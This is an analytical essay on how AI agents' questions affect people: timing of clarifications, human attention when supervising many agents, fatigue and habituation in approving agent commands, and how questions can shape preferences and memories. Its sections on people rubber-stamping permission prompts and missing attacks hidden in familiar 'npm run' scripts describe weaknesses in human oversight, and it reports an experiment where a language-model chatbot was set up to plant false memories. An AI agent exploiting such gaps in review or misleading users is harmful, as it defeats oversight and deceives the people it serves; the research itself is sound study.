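In the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having had it from the start, but by 30% of the way through, success had already fallen to 50%. The paper explains this by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing detail. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on it, then the value of the answer at that time has an upper limit:

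V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

When an agent books a trip, nearly every action depends on the city but few depend on the seat, so C rises quickly if the city is missing. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done, which is true if it has bought a non-refundable ticket but not if it has only drafted an itinerary.

The results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In the program repairs, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. In the short tasks, a late goal made almost no difference, and only a late input seemed to do harm, in a sample of 28 task-model pairs. In the third set, simulated office work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing hardly mattered. There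 is better evidence that late answers waste work. In the program repairs, agents took an average of 0.7 unneeded actions before a message at 10%, and 10.4 before one at 90%.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which three models from late 2025 could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which seems harsh because every task was missing a detail, though some of the details turned out not to matter.

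Asking halfway through is often bad for the person as well, because by then they have probably started something else. Just after giving an instruction, the traveller is still thinking about the trip, so a question about the city barely interrupts them, and the answer is most useful then. An agent should therefore try to foresee its important questions and ask them before it begins.

An agent can't ask every question at the start, because some problems appear only later, such as a full hotel. It then has to weigh the person's convenience against the progress of the work. Suppose the answer is worth 6 now and its value falls by 0.5 a minute, and that asking costs 4 while the traveller is writing but 1 once they stop. Asking now gives a net value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting t minutes for a break gives 6 − 0.5t − 1 = 5 − 0.5t, which is higher if the break comes in less than six minutes. If the agent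 can meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the hotel, such as comparing flights, the answer loses value more slowly, so the agent can wait longer.

### Many agents, one person

The experiments involved one source of interruptions at a time, but a person may now supervise several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the workforce at the company that makes the Claude models, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to a Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), this figure includes agents under an employee's direct guidance but not fleets that run on their own. The summary lists usage logs, surveys, calendars and 17 in-depth interviews among the study's evidence.

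*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) also gives the figure as a share of session time. The summary line of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article instead gives it as 80% of session delays, which is a different quantity. If delays made up a tenth of a session, 80% of them would be only 8% of the session.

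According to Fortin, one employee likened managing the agents to minding small children, who make as much fuss over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. An employee has to read each request to find out whether it can wait. The share of interactive sessions that staff devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. All of this evidence comes from one company, whose staff use its own product unusually heavily, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything.

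The 80% figure measures the agents' time, so it is a poor guide to how much their questions burden people. An agent that asks something at six in the evening and gets a reply at nine the next morning has been idle for 15 hours, but the person may have spent ten seconds replying. Some of the waiting may not involve a question, since an agent that has finished its work and needs a new instruction is also waiting for input. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

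Less idle time for agents can even mean more interruptions for the user. An agent that works for two minutes, asks a question, and waits eight minutes for the answer is idle 80% of the time and interrupts its user every ten minutes. Five such agents are also idle 80% of the time, but together they interrupt every two minutes, the rate in Mark's email experiment. If the user answers each question in two minutes instead of eight, the agents' idle time drops to 50%, but the questions arrive every 48 seconds.

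## What happens to people's answers when they are asked too often?

Someone who gets a question from an agent every 48 seconds may answer the fiftieth less carefully than the first. A traveller who approves a fare without reading it at the end of such a day may be fatigued, meaning that the earlier answers have left them less able or willing to make an effort. They may have habituated to the prompt and no longer take in what it contains. They may be satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Or they may have reasonably decided not to read it, because the last 200 prompts were harmless and reading takes time.

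The agent receives the same quick "yes" in each case, but the explanations make different predictions about what would bring careful answers back.

| Explanation | What should bring back careful answers | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A rest | Unfamiliar questions suffer as much as familiar ones |
| Habituation | A prompt that looks different, or time away from it | Other kinds of question still get a careful answer |
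| Satisficing | An easier question, or more reason to care about it | Reversing the order of the options changes the answer |
| A reasonable decision not to read | Higher stakes, or more frequent danger | People still read the prompts that seem risky |

Rest should reduce both fatigue and habituation, so better answers after a lunch break wouldn't show which one had been the problem. Changing the prompt's colour would help tell them apart, because it should make the prompt less familiar without making people less tired. More than one explanation may also apply. For example, a traveller who sensibly skips harmless prompts for a month may keep skipping them out of habit after the AI agent gets access to their bank account.

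### Surveys and labels

Survey researchers can test how a long survey affects people's answers by asking some people a question early and others late. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak did this in a web survey and reported in 2009 that people gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to later questions. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (2023), Jeong and colleagues randomized the order of questions in long household surveys in Liberia and Malawi. An extra hour of interviewing made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question and lowered the food spending they reported by 25%.

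Because the order was random, the later questions were no harder on average, so the decline must come from what preceded them. Both fatigue and satisficing remain possible explanations. Someone who notices that answering "we bought no rice" avoids three more questions about rice can shorten the interview without being tired.

Projects that pay people to label data rarely randomize this way. *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) reports that the time people took on real labelling tasks varied by item and by person. An annotator who slows down in the afternoon may therefore just have reached harder items. Active learning can make this more likely, because the examples a model is least certain about may also be hard for people.

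Developers of language models show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to repeat some of these judgments without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the expected rate if each choice independently has an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Since people may be this inconsistent even when fresh, 68% agreement between their morning and evening choices is not evidence of fatigue.

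*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may prefer different answers, such as more validating ones, and that models would then learn this preference. Developers usually test what a model has learned against further choices by the same group of raters, so if strain affects those choices too, the test will miss the problem. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, not a measurement. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) took fatigue into account when choosing whom to ask, but the 4% performance loss in its results seems to be a setting of the simulation rather than something observed in its annotators.

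Annotators can also agree often without reading what they are judging. In the first round of *WarBias* (2026), a project on stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, reviewers accepted 90.5% of the sets of sentences they checked, and two reviewers of the same set agreed 83.4% of the time. Two people who each accepted 90.5% of the sets at random, without reading them, would agree 82.8% of the time (0.905² + 0.095²). In the second round, the researchers planted errors in some sets, and reviewers caught 79.8% of them. So most of these reviewers were reading, which their rate of agreement could not have shown.

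People may keep answering even when they dislike being asked. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used paper shapes to teach a robot simple concepts, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle above a square. In one version the robot asked a question after every example. In the others it asked only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited questions, or never.

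Questions helped the robot learn. Without them, only 6 of the 24 teachers taught the concept exactly. But some people felt bombarded by the robot that asked constantly, and they rated themselves as less in control. One found teaching it "really easy because I didn't have to think". Teachers answered a larger share of this robot's questions than in the other two versions, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more. One likely reason is that the robot that asked less often used more of its questions on things it could already work out, and teachers noticed this and declined to answer. When a question was useful, they were more likely to decline it if the robot asked constantly. The sessions were too short to show the effects of a week of questions, but they do show that people can answer a high proportion of questions even when they have stopped following the task.

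### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. The most famous evidence for it is Danziger and colleagues' 2011 study of Israeli parole judges, who granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one.

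Declutter The Mind's *Decision Fatigue* summarizes the objections to the parole study. The cases were not in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any hour, tended to come later in each session. Critics also found the effect implausibly large for something a snack could reverse. The judges may still have grown tired, but the study can't separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of case order.

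Such claims draw on ego depletion, the wider theory that self-control depends on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories registered their analysis in advance and ran the same experiment on 2,141 people. According to Risely, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). An effect that small would hardly matter, though the result applies to one laboratory task and not to a full day's work.

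Telephone nurses are a better comparison for someone who answers an agent's questions all day. A tired nurse's easy option is to send the caller to another health professional the same day. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) tested whether nurses did this more as they tired, using about 4,000 calls. In 2025, Andersson and colleagues published a far larger test in Communications Psychology, again with an analysis plan registered in advance. It covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, and Risely quotes its conclusion that there was "no evidence for decision fatigue".

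The wider literature is less clear. The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* reports that Maier and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies and found a significant effect in 45% of the tests. Chance alone should produce about 5%, but many of the remaining effects could have arisen because different kinds of cases were scheduled at different times. In one study, surgeons were 33% less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw near the end of a shift, but those patients may have differed from the ones seen earlier.

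These results are evidence against the idea that every decision reduces a person's capacity for the next one. They don't show that an agent can ask questions without limit, because each call a nurse takes is about a new patient who may be seriously ill, whereas many of an agent's prompts look alike and nearly always turn out to be harmless.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Repeated computer warnings are much closer to that situation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as people saw the same warning repeatedly. It also fell for pictures of ordinary software, but less steeply. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that a large drop had already occurred by the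 second viewing. The researchers concluded that people overlook warnings because the brain responds this way to anything familiar, not because they are lazy or careless.

A weaker response in the brain need not lead to a worse decision, since a driver can recognize a stop sign with almost no effort and still stop. A three-week field experiment with 102 students measured how people act on repeated warnings. Each weekday the students downloaded and ranked phone apps from an online store, and before each download a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and they had passed a quiz on the list.

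When warned about risky apps, students rejected 87% of them at the start but only 64% after three weeks. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is too few to tire anyone. About half the students always saw the same design, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 55%. The others saw a warning whose appearance kept changing, for example with a new colour or an animation, and their rate fell only to 76%. Both designs asked for the same permissions and took about the same effort to read, so the 21-point gap is good evidence of habituation.

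Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Installing risky apps never harmed the students, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. That could have lowered the rate in both groups, but it can't easily explain why it fell so much further in one group. Students also became more careful again after a day or more without warnings, which is consistent with either habituation or fatigue.

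### The 1,053 testers

Coding agents produce far more than five prompts a day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can run commands on a programmer's computer, and for most of its history it asked permission before running many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people check these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but they didn't know on what.

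Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition probably explains part of the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers met the command late or whether its timing was randomized. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the swap, the late group would contain more hasty testers, and its refusal rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined.

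Five testers in six approved the command even before they had seen many prompts that day, so neither tiredness nor boredom with the session can be the main reason. Some may have grown used to such prompts in their regular jobs, and some may not have understood the command. Many may have seen no reason to read it, because the project wasn't theirs and they would lose nothing if it were damaged. Programmers working on their own code have more to lose and may do better. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

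Anthropic published these results in the announcement that an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so a low score for human reviewers helped its case. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims but readily accepted that people click through prompts: "Confirmation fatigue is real". A follow-up study could distinguish between the explanations by fining some testers for approving a dangerous command, varying the look of the prompts for others, and asking everyone afterwards what the command would have done.

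Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence for that, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous and the user objected to nothing else. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The rise could mean that people had become less careful or that the agent had begun to propose better commands.

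By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. We would expect general fatigue to dull their responses to plans too. Habituation fits better, since each plan is different and contains something to disagree with. But plans may be wrong more often than commands, in which case attentive users would also reject plans more often.

Some users have stopped the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts off. Habituation doesn't explain this well, because a person who clicks "don't ask again" has noticed the prompts and chosen to stop them.

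### Growing trust or less reading?

People might also approve more because the agent has proved reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews in which 400 people judged changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

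Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval of the agents' code: justified trust, a growing workload, and habituation. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change has less to complain about, so comments would fall even if people read just as closely. The agents also received updates during the study, which would explain why approval rose only for their code. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is evidence against that explanation, but the two are hard to separate because everyone gains experience as time passes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. Counting the bugs later found in approved changes would help to decide between these explanations.

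In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes without any review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. For example, if a traveller approved 200 fares without reading them, an agent that learned from those approvals would wrongly conclude that the traveller likes every fare it finds.

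### When clicking through is reasonable

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read. Reading all 1,000 to catch the dangerous one takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. That is worth the time if the dangerous prompt would approve a command that wipes a customer database, but not if the command would only delete a file that takes an hour to recreate.

More generally, write p for the chance that a prompt is dangerous, d for the chance that someone who reads it recognizes the danger, L for the loss they would prevent, and t for the time it takes to read. If L and t are in the same units, reading is worthwhile when

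p · d · L > t

A reader who recognizes four out of five dangers (d = 0.8) needs about 3.5 hours of reading for each one they catch. The chance of danger also varies from prompt to prompt. If a command that lists files does harm once in 100,000 times, a reader who recognizes every danger would need 278 hours to catch one harmful case. If a command that deletes files does harm once in 50 times, the same reader would need just over eight minutes. It makes sense to approve the first kind without reading it and to read the second.

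But to follow this policy, people have to glance at each prompt to see which kind it is. If a glance takes one second, 1,000 of them take about 17 minutes, and a glance should be enough to catch a command as plainly dangerous as the one in Anthropic's experiment. A programmer with valuable files at risk would find it hard to justify missing that command to save so little time. L was close to zero for a tester with nothing at risk, so even a glance wasn't worth the time.

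The user's own loss may also be the wrong measure of harm. A programmer who approves a command that exposes customers' data may suffer little while the customers suffer a lot. Approving requests without reading them carefully can then be reasonable for the programmer, even though it protects other people poorly.

People do notice more when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or block an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of these on average, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. The players chose to take part and knew what to look for, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from Anthropic's testers. But the game's results suggest that many people can recognize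 a dangerous command when they have a reason to look.

Players did much worse when a threat had a familiar name. The command "npm run" starts a script stored in a project, and programmers use it all the time. Players missed 52.5% of attacks hidden in these scripts, compared with 28.4% of other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code, even though the game displayed the suspicious contents in a log just above the prompt. An attacker can therefore exploit people who read only what looks unusual.

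Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information the person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to a mode that approved everything. Without it, a session could involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. If a careful reader could recognize only one danger in ten from prompts like that, they would have to read for 28 hours to catch one.

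## Can a question change the preference it asks about?

A traveller might read every prompt carefully and still give an answer that depends on how the agent asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets such as these:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

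On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets and said which one in each pair they preferred. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers one bet to another should ask more for it. The table shows the students' answers across six pairs.

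| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the P bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the $ bet 88% of the time. Which bet they favored depended largely on the form of the question. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the P bet, later asking a higher price for the $ bet. They had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and the ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

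Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet differently from how they choose between two. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds, usually by too little. The price of the $ bet starts at $16 and stays too high, while the price of the P bet starts at $4 and needs little adjustment. When people choose between the bets, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight.

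The reversals persisted when 14 students played for money. The experimenter showed them everything three times and reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones, but 11 of the 14 reversed at least once. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. But he finally priced the bet he had chosen at 400 points and the other at 550.

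Someone who acts on such answers can lose points without playing either bet. The experimenter sells him the second bet for 550, lets him swap it for the one he prefers, and buys that one back for 400. He is now 150 points poorer and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. When Lichtenstein asked, the student said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

### Construction or noise?

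Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concludes from two decades of such experiments that people often build a preference while they are answering, and build it differently for different questions. Slovic makes this claim about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. The claim needn't hold for a traveller with a feather allergy, who will want a synthetic pillow however the agent asks.

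The differences can be very large. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. A designer who wanted to know how much people will pay for safety would get opposite answers from two reasonable questions.

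The rival view is that people have stable preferences and report them with random errors. The simple version that Lichtenstein and Slovic tested can't produce the percentages in the table. It assumes that a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that students make errors at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Matching the percentages would require p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

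More careful versions of the noise view allow errors to be more likely in one direction than the other. Someone unsure what the $ bet is worth might ask for $7 without being obviously wrong, but nobody would ask that much for the P bet, which pays at most $4. Uncertainty could therefore raise the price of the $ bet more than the price of the P bet. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, classified a considerable fraction of reversals as pricing errors and found that errors in choosing mattered little.

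Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found evidence for both explanations. Instead of asking for a price, they gave people a sum of cash and asked what chance of winning they would need to trade it for a bet. Reversals became less common, which suggests that asking for a price had caused some of them. A model in which people choose with some randomness could explain the rest.

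Repeating the questions is a more direct test, since random errors should largely cancel out. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had 184 people price the same bets several times and choose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money. For a bet with a £50 prize, people's typical stated prices averaged £18.32, but their choices implied it was worth only £6.55. For a bet with a £12 prize and a higher chance of winning, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. Reversals nearly vanished when the researchers inferred both values from choices, but remained strong when people named prices.

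Noise alone can't explain that gap. People who named high prices for one big-prize bet also tended to do so for another (a rank correlation of 0.92), so they weren't answering haphazardly. Each kind of question produced its own fairly consistent set of answers, and Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set people's true preferences.

An agent that asks the same question ten times will get a more precise answer, but may still be wrong about how the person would answer a different question. For example, a traveller may choose the hotel beside the office but say they would pay more for the one by the sea, and the agent can't work out which to book by averaging repeated answers to each question.

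Some people know they have no definite answer. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, by Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), treats this as a possible cause of inconsistent choices. It describes an experiment in which people could pay a small cost to select a specific option, which makes sense only for someone who cares which option they get. An agent could learn something similar more easily by accepting "I don't mind" as an answer.

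### From answering to acting

Questions can also affect what people do afterwards, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Steven Sherman reported it in 1980. He asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable, and 31% of them later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those he hadn't asked.

Later studies found much smaller effects. The table gives the averages from four reviews, in standard deviations. The last column roughly converts each average into how many people would act after a question if half would have acted without one.

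| Review | Average effect | 95% interval | Share who would act, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health behaviour only, 2015 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 54% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 56% |
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 61% |
| Spangenberg and colleagues, 2016 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 | 62% |

The lower figures are probably nearer the truth. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. The 2015 review found signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and warned that even 0.09 might be too high. Two large trials with plans registered in advance, one on bowel cancer screening and one on organ donation, found no effect.

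The effect also varies a lot around the average. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests and found larger effects among students and for behaviours that are easy and socially approved. They found little support for any of the leading explanations, such as that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, or that people feel uncomfortable when they fall short of what they predicted.

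A question can change people's behaviour without changing their preferences, because it may remind them of something they already wanted to do. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) brings together five experiments in which some households answered surveys and others didn't. Surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance in the three experiments on health, but didn't affect borrowing in the two on small loans. Zwane and colleagues suggest that limited attention explains the pattern, since people can forget to treat their water but may not need a survey to remember that they are short of money.

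Reminders don't explain every result so easily. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product increased purchases. But repeatedly asking people who had little intention of buying made them less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product. If the same happens with travel, an agent that asks an unenthusiastic traveller every morning whether they still want to go may make them less likely to go, though it would have little effect on someone who makes the trip every month.

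Giving an answer might itself change a preference, if people come to like whatever they picked. Many psychology experiments report this, but most used ratings or imaginary choices. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) tested it with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the researchers could randomize whether people picked or rejected the original. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. People picked the original about equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it.

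This large, preregistered experiment is good evidence that clicking on an option doesn't by itself create a taste for it. But participants could see all the prizes and odds in the lotteries, and they didn't need to think about what mattered to them to make the first choice. A traveller deciding for the first time whether quiet is worth a longer walk does need to do that thinking, which the experiment deliberately excluded.

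### Hypothetical and leading questions

A question may also introduce an idea that the person wouldn't otherwise have considered. In experiments that Gavan Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv published in 2001, people answered hypothetical questions, such as how their eating habits would change if scientists found that cakes and pastries had major health benefits. People who had answered this question were more likely to choose cake over fruit afterwards, but they didn't think it had influenced them. The effect was stronger when people had thought harder about the question, even though careful attention protects against many of the other problems with prompts.

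An agent could produce a similar effect without saying anything false. It might ask a traveller, "If the hotel turned out to be noisy, would you want to move?" This may be a sensible way to plan ahead, but a traveller who has pictured a noisy night may prefer another hotel, even though nobody has given them evidence that the first one is noisy.

Wording can change memories too. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students estimated about 41 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, and 34 when it said they "hit" each other. In a second experiment with 150 students, the researchers asked a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 32% of the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of students who were not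 asked about speed.

Samantha Chan and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated this kind of experiment with a chatbot in 2024. Two hundred people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, though they had arrived on foot. Some answered on a form, some talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some talked to one that ran on a language model. A control group got no misleading questions.

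The language model misled people on 36.4% of the points covered by its misleading questions. That was about 1.7 times the rate for the form and more than three times the rate for the control group. The false memories were just as common a week later. The form contained the same misleading questions, so their wording can't explain the whole effect. When someone accepted a false detail, the language model also confirmed it and elaborated on it.

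The researchers had set up the chatbot to mislead, so we can't infer from the experiment how often an ordinary assistant would plant a false memory. But an assistant can accidentally ask a question that contains a false assumption and then agree with the reply. This can affect preferences because they often rest on memories. If an assistant asks "Did the street noise at your last hotel bother you?" about a hotel on a quiet street, and then sympathizes with a vague "a bit, maybe", the traveller may come to remember noise that wasn't there and avoid that hotel next time.

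### Systems that learn from the answers

When developers train a model on people's comparisons, they have to assume a rule for how people turn their values into choices. If people follow a different rule, the model will learn the wrong values even from honest answers. Suppose two agents are halfway through booking a trip. One has spent nothing but missed the only direct flight, and the other has paid 300 for it. Someone who compares the results so far will prefer the first agent, while someone who compares the quality of the decisions will prefer the second.

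In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the rule, rather than look for a rule that fitted people better. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such comparisons. The researchers showed one group the quantities that the rule uses, trained a second group to follow it, and changed the wording of the question for a third, for instance by asking about the quality of the decisions. All three methods moved people's choices towards the rule the researchers had picked.

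The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their values without changing the values themselves. They could separate the two because people in the experiments learned how many points each outcome in a simple game was worth, so the values were fixed before anyone asked about them. A traveller choosing a hotel has no assigned points for quiet, price and distance. If the traveller hasn't decided how much each matters, teaching them a rule for comparing hotels may also determine what they want.

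The same ambiguity affects systems that interview people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model ask people about their preferences, such as which articles they would like to read. The model often predicted people's judgments of new cases better from these interviews than from instructions those people had written themselves. People also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

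Such questions may have reminded people of things they already cared about, or led them to care about new ones. The model's better predictions don't show which happened, because people judged the new cases after the interview. If the model's questions got someone interested in an author's credentials, the model would correctly predict that credentials mattered to them. A control group that judged the same cases without an interview could show whether the questions had shifted people's judgments on average, though not which individuals had changed their minds.

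### Questions worth asking anyway

Fear of changing someone's mind can be a bad reason not to ask a question. In 2014, Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of whether asking people about suicide might put the idea in their heads, as many have worried. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the people who were asked, and some results suggested that asking might help. The questions mostly came from researchers and clinicians, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that asks clumsily or ignores the answer. But it is strong enough to reject a general rule that asking about something makes it more likely.

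Questions can also improve people's reasoning. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasons given for a claim supported it. Some people got no help, some got an AI system's explanation of whether the argument worked, and some got the same point as a question, which left them to draw the conclusion. People who got questions were better at recognizing bad arguments than people who got explanations.

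Those questions also influenced people, since the system chose which step of the argument to draw attention to. We can call the influence helpful because the researchers could use logic to judge the answers. Asking whether the traveller has noticed that the flight lands after the meeting starts is helpful for the same reason, but there is no such standard for judging answers to "would you rather be near the sea?"

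### What would an accurate answer be?

If a traveller had no view about the sea before the agent asked, their answer can't accurately report an earlier preference. A designer could instead require the answer to predict what the traveller will later say or do. That is easy to check, but an answer the question created can meet this requirement, because someone who has just decided that they like the sea may keep saying so.

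A better requirement is that the answer stays the same when the question changes. If the traveller favours the same hotel when choosing, when naming a price and when the order of the options is reversed, the agent has more reason to rely on that answer. This test can still mislead, because two questions can produce the same answer by leading people into the same error. Collins and James noticed in their own data that people who made more mistakes within a task sometimes showed fewer reversals between tasks.

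Another test is whether the person stands by the answer once they understand how the question affected it. Lichtenstein and Slovic came close to testing this when they interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how their answers could be used to make them lose points repeatedly, and two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. But the interviewer pushed harder the longer a student held out, so some of the nine who changed may have given in to pressure from the check itself without being convinced.

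Drawing on earlier work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, Slovic suggests that people who elicit values should think of themselves as architects, not archaeologists. They help someone build a preference that the person can defend, rather than uncover one that already exists. An agent working this way might lay out what each hotel offers, let the traveller say which differences matter, and point out when two answers conflict. This takes far longer than asking "sea or city?", so it is worth doing for a move abroad but hardly for one night's stay.

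Slovic also describes an objection from the philosopher Douglas MacLean's writing on medical consent. Doctors increasingly leave the main decision to the patient, on the grounds that this respects the patient's own wishes. MacLean argued that this justification fails if the doctor's explanation helps create those wishes. The doctor has to deliberately help form the preference without dominating the patient, and MacLean offered no simple rule for doing so.

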